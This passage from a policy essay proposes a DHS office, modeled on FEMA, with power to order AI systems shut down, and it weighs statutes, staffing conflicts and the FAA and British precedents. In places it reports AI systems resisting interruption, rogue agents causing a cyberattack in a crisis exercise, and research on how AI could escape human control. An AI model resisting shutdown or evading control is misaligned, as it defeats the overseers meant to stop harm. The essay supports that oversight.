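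The law should also say whether the head may issue a second order after a reversal. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, the Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the suspension. The department withdrew it and issued another with the same effect. Perez reports that an appeals court held this wasn't contempt because the injunction covered only the first suspension. The head of an AI office might do the same unless the statute required new evidence for a second order.

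### Adapting FEMA's clauses

FEMA's statute is a useful starting point for the office's law, but copying it unchanged would also copy its gaps. The versions in the right-hand column are suggestions, and no bill contains all of them.

| Subject | FEMA | AI office |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | Knowledge of emergency management and homeland security; five years of executive experience in any field | Knowledge of how to test or secure advanced AI; five years leading teams in a safety-critical field |
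| Advice | Principal adviser to the President and the secretary; must advise on request | Same title; may also send both of them an unrequested warning at the same time |
| Congress | May make recommendations after informing the secretary | Must also report any order that the secretary refuses or reverses |
| Staff and functions | Secretary may not substantially reduce the agency's functions or divert its assets for continuing use elsewhere | Same, with no reassignment of staff without the head's consent; the inspector general reviews disputes |
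| Acting heads | General vacancies law | A qualified deputy takes over; the time limit covers anyone who uses the head's powers |
| Second posts | No ban in the clauses on the administrator | No other post for the head, including an acting head |

Safety-critical fields would include aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, so people who have never worked for an AI company could qualify. The statute should define "leading teams," because the dispute over Cameron Hamilton's qualifications at FEMA was partly about an undefined phrase. If the head's background is mainly technical, the deputy should have managed emergencies.

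FEMA's statute also requires the administrator to present a range of options when giving advice, as the administrator considers appropriate, according to the text on OpenJurist. For an AI incident, the options could run from suspending one account to shutting down the whole system, with a cost estimate for each. Katrina suggests why this matters, since Michael Brown warned about the storm without asking for much. If an AI system cut off a city's electricity, however, two principal advisers would be involved. The law could have the AI head advise on stopping the system and FEMA's head advise on helping the city.

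The reporting clause fills a gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which requires the secretary to tell Congress about every order but not about a decision to refuse one. If the secretary wrongly dismissed a warning, Congress might not learn of it until after a disaster. The report could be classified, and a president might insist on reviewing it first, as President Bush did with recommendations from FEMA's head.

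Protected staff can do little without money. Secretary Noem's sign-off rule held up FEMA's spending even though FEMA's legal protections were in force. Congress could let the head of the AI office spend a fixed amount on each incident, say $10 million, without the secretary's signature. The money would pay for outside experts and computing time.

The clause on acting heads responds to the 18 months that FEMA spent under temporary leaders. It would have to state that it replaces the general vacancies law, or a president might claim the right to choose between them. The ban on second posts would have stopped David Richardson from running FEMA and DHS's weapons of mass destruction office at the same time.

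If the head is to have the power to decide, the statute must also assign that power to the head by name. Otherwise, the secretary could take it back with a memo.

### Hiring from the companies the office would regulate

Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recommends a permanent testing agency at NIST, staffed by well-paid, nonpartisan technical experts. Higher pay would also help a DHS office recruit from AI companies, but it wouldn't remove the conflicts of interest that come with hiring from them.

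Federal law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, and an official who owns shares in a company can often comply by staying out of its cases. Staying out would work badly in an AI office because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, and shutting down one company's model helps its competitors. An official with shares in any of them has a stake in almost every important case.

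The better rule is to make staff sell any shares in regulated companies before they start. Some good candidates would refuse, especially if their shares were hard to sell. Staff might also go easy on a company where they hoped to work later, so Congress could bar them from joining any regulated company for a year or two after leaving, though that too would put some people off. Still, both rules seem better than a complete ban on hiring the companies' former employees.

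In an emergency, the office might still depend on the company under investigation. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran a crisis exercise four times, with players acting as the President's senior security advisers. Many players wanted the government to be able to analyze an AI system quickly, but they noted that most of the talent was in the private sector and thought the government might need to partner with AI companies. To prepare, the office could sign contracts with university researchers.

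Britain has built up more of this expertise inside government. Its AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for the equivalent American agency, according to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*. The institute tests the most powerful models before release, and in October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

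The institute has no statute like the ones proposed for DHS, and Perez found that Britain had no binding AI law as of July 2026. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the institute has nonetheless been able to evaluate the latest models after working with their developers and the US government. Companies may well be more open with a tester that can't shut them down. But a company can refuse to cooperate, and then the institute's knowledge is of limited use.

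The British government now also seems to want something closer to an emergency service. Its 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). If the unit stays separate from the institute, companies could keep talking to the testers without feeling that they were talking to the police. But the unit would then have to get the testers' knowledge quickly in an emergency.

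### How far the FEMA comparison goes

China also classifies AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). A Chinese standards committee has adopted the country's four phases of emergency response for AI: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. These phases are a sensible way to organize the work, even though AI incidents behave differently from hurricanes.

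Unlike a hurricane, which people can see coming and recognize, an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary cyberattack. In the exercise that Smith and colleagues ran, players faced a huge cyberattack of unknown origin and learned about a week later in the story that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it. The responses they preferred depended on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI, and those responses were incompatible. The CISA route has an advantage here, because CISA's staff already handle cyberattacks and might notice that something was odd.

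Hurricanes give emergency managers regular practice. Perez used two language models to classify 1,213 reported incidents of AI harm and found only two in which a system resisted interruption, too few for anyone to gain much experience. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that damaging incidents may become a persistent feature of life as AI agents spread. That would be harmful, but it would give an office more practice.

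The same data give reason to doubt that a new legal power would help much. In 35 incidents with highly autonomous systems, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to carry it out. What was missing was technology in 30 of them and legal authority in only five. Most of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about the systems Congress has in mind. Still, an office that can order a system to stop but can't check that it has stopped will be much less useful than its legal powers suggest.

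Emergency management is an established profession, while specialists in AI safety still disagree about basic methods. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which abilities could let an AI system escape human control or on the best warning signs, and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. A law can require the head to have "knowledge of advanced AI," but two people with equally good credentials may disagree about whether to shut a system down. The office should therefore record dissenting views and send them to the secretary with its advice.

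The office also risks planning for the wrong emergency, as FEMA's history shows. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of the 15 national scenarios that shaped FEMA's list of needed capabilities involved terrorism. Britain's risk register ranked an influenza pandemic first from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans didn't account for the spread of COVID-19 by people without symptoms.

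Mengesha and colleagues propose testing a government's capabilities against a wide range of scenarios, without first ranking the scenarios by likelihood. In a pilot, they rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber threats than for losing control of an AI system. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities, none of which had a substitute. Containing a system already in use was decisive without severe side effects in 32 percent of all scenarios, compared with 4 percent for mobilizing institutions. That supports having a shutdown power, but the team assigned these ratings itself and calls them preliminary.

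A shutdown order also differs from most of FEMA's work because it would take away a service that people and businesses use, whereas FEMA mainly sends help, which few people oppose. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can ground aircraft, is a better comparison in this respect. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the FAA grounded the plane before anyone had established the cause. It let the planes fly again only after airlines had made specific fixes. Perez points out that AI law has no similar procedure for deciding when a system may return to service.

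The FAA's record somewhat weakens the case for a head with the power to decide. The FAA is a specialist agency with its own legal power, yet it grounded the 737 MAX on March 13, two days after China and one day after Europe. It had relied on Boeing employees for much of the plane's certification, so it may have been too ready to trust the company. An AI office staffed largely by former employees of AI companies could make the same mistake.

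### Objections to the office

Many people will object that a specialist shouldn't be able to shut down a product that hospitals and banks depend on. A secretary can weigh the danger against the economic damage, and the public can hold the President responsible for the choice. If the head of the office could order the shutdown, the secretary could still reverse the order and the President could fire the head, but a reversal can't undo the harm from several days without the service.

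As a compromise, Congress could let the AI head suspend a system for a few days and leave anything longer to the secretary. This would keep most of the speed of letting the head decide, and the secretary would be responsible for any lasting shutdown. American law has precedents for this. The Clean Air Act lets the federal environmental regulator issue emergency orders that last up to 60 days when going to court isn't practicable, according to Perez. California lets any refinery employee recommend a shutdown and lets the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

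The office might also have little to do between emergencies. The Future Society, an AI policy organization, notes that there is no federal plan for when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, so writing one could fill much of the first year. After that, the office could take on the work Wasil and colleagues propose for an emergency office, which includes forecasting dangerous abilities, talking regularly to the companies and making sure that agencies know their roles. They also want regular drills and a hotline for worried employees. In an AI emergency, the government might have to halt a system's development, protect the model from theft and bring experts together within 48 hours. Staff who have practiced these steps should complete them faster.

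That is enough work for a small office, but Congress might not keep paying for it. Preparation is hard to measure, and DHS's weapons of mass destruction office lost support without a catastrophe to justify it. An underused office might also look for reasons to use its powers, and the AI Kill Switch Act's loose definition of an incident would make this easier.

Some critics don't want DHS to have the power at all. Adam Thierer, a technology policy specialist at the R Street Institute, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against cyber intrusions. He thought misuse was much more likely, and that companies might do only what the law required instead of competing on safety. He would be right about speed in the hospital example, where even the deciding head takes 19 hours and the company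 could have acted at once. The power would matter mainly when a company couldn't see the danger or refused to act. An expert head offers little protection against misuse if the President can replace that person, so strict time limits and quick access to a court matter more.

The strongest objection is probably that DHS is the wrong department for the office. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) recommends making the Commerce Department's CAISI, which already tests advanced models, the lead agency on AI risks. The paper would still use CISA's incident response plans and have AI companies help update them. A Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Energy Department evaluate the likelihood of losing control of AI systems, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

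DHS has the advantage of already working with the hospitals, utilities and state governments that an AI incident might harm. Those relationships matter most once the damage has begun, but deciding whether to stop the model depends mostly on knowledge of the model itself. If Congress chooses DHS anyway, it should place some of CAISI's testers in the new office permanently and pay for their replacements at Commerce. Otherwise the office would begin with borrowed staff, as DHS's first cybersecurity division did, and would have to ask another department for help before it could tell the secretary what had happened.
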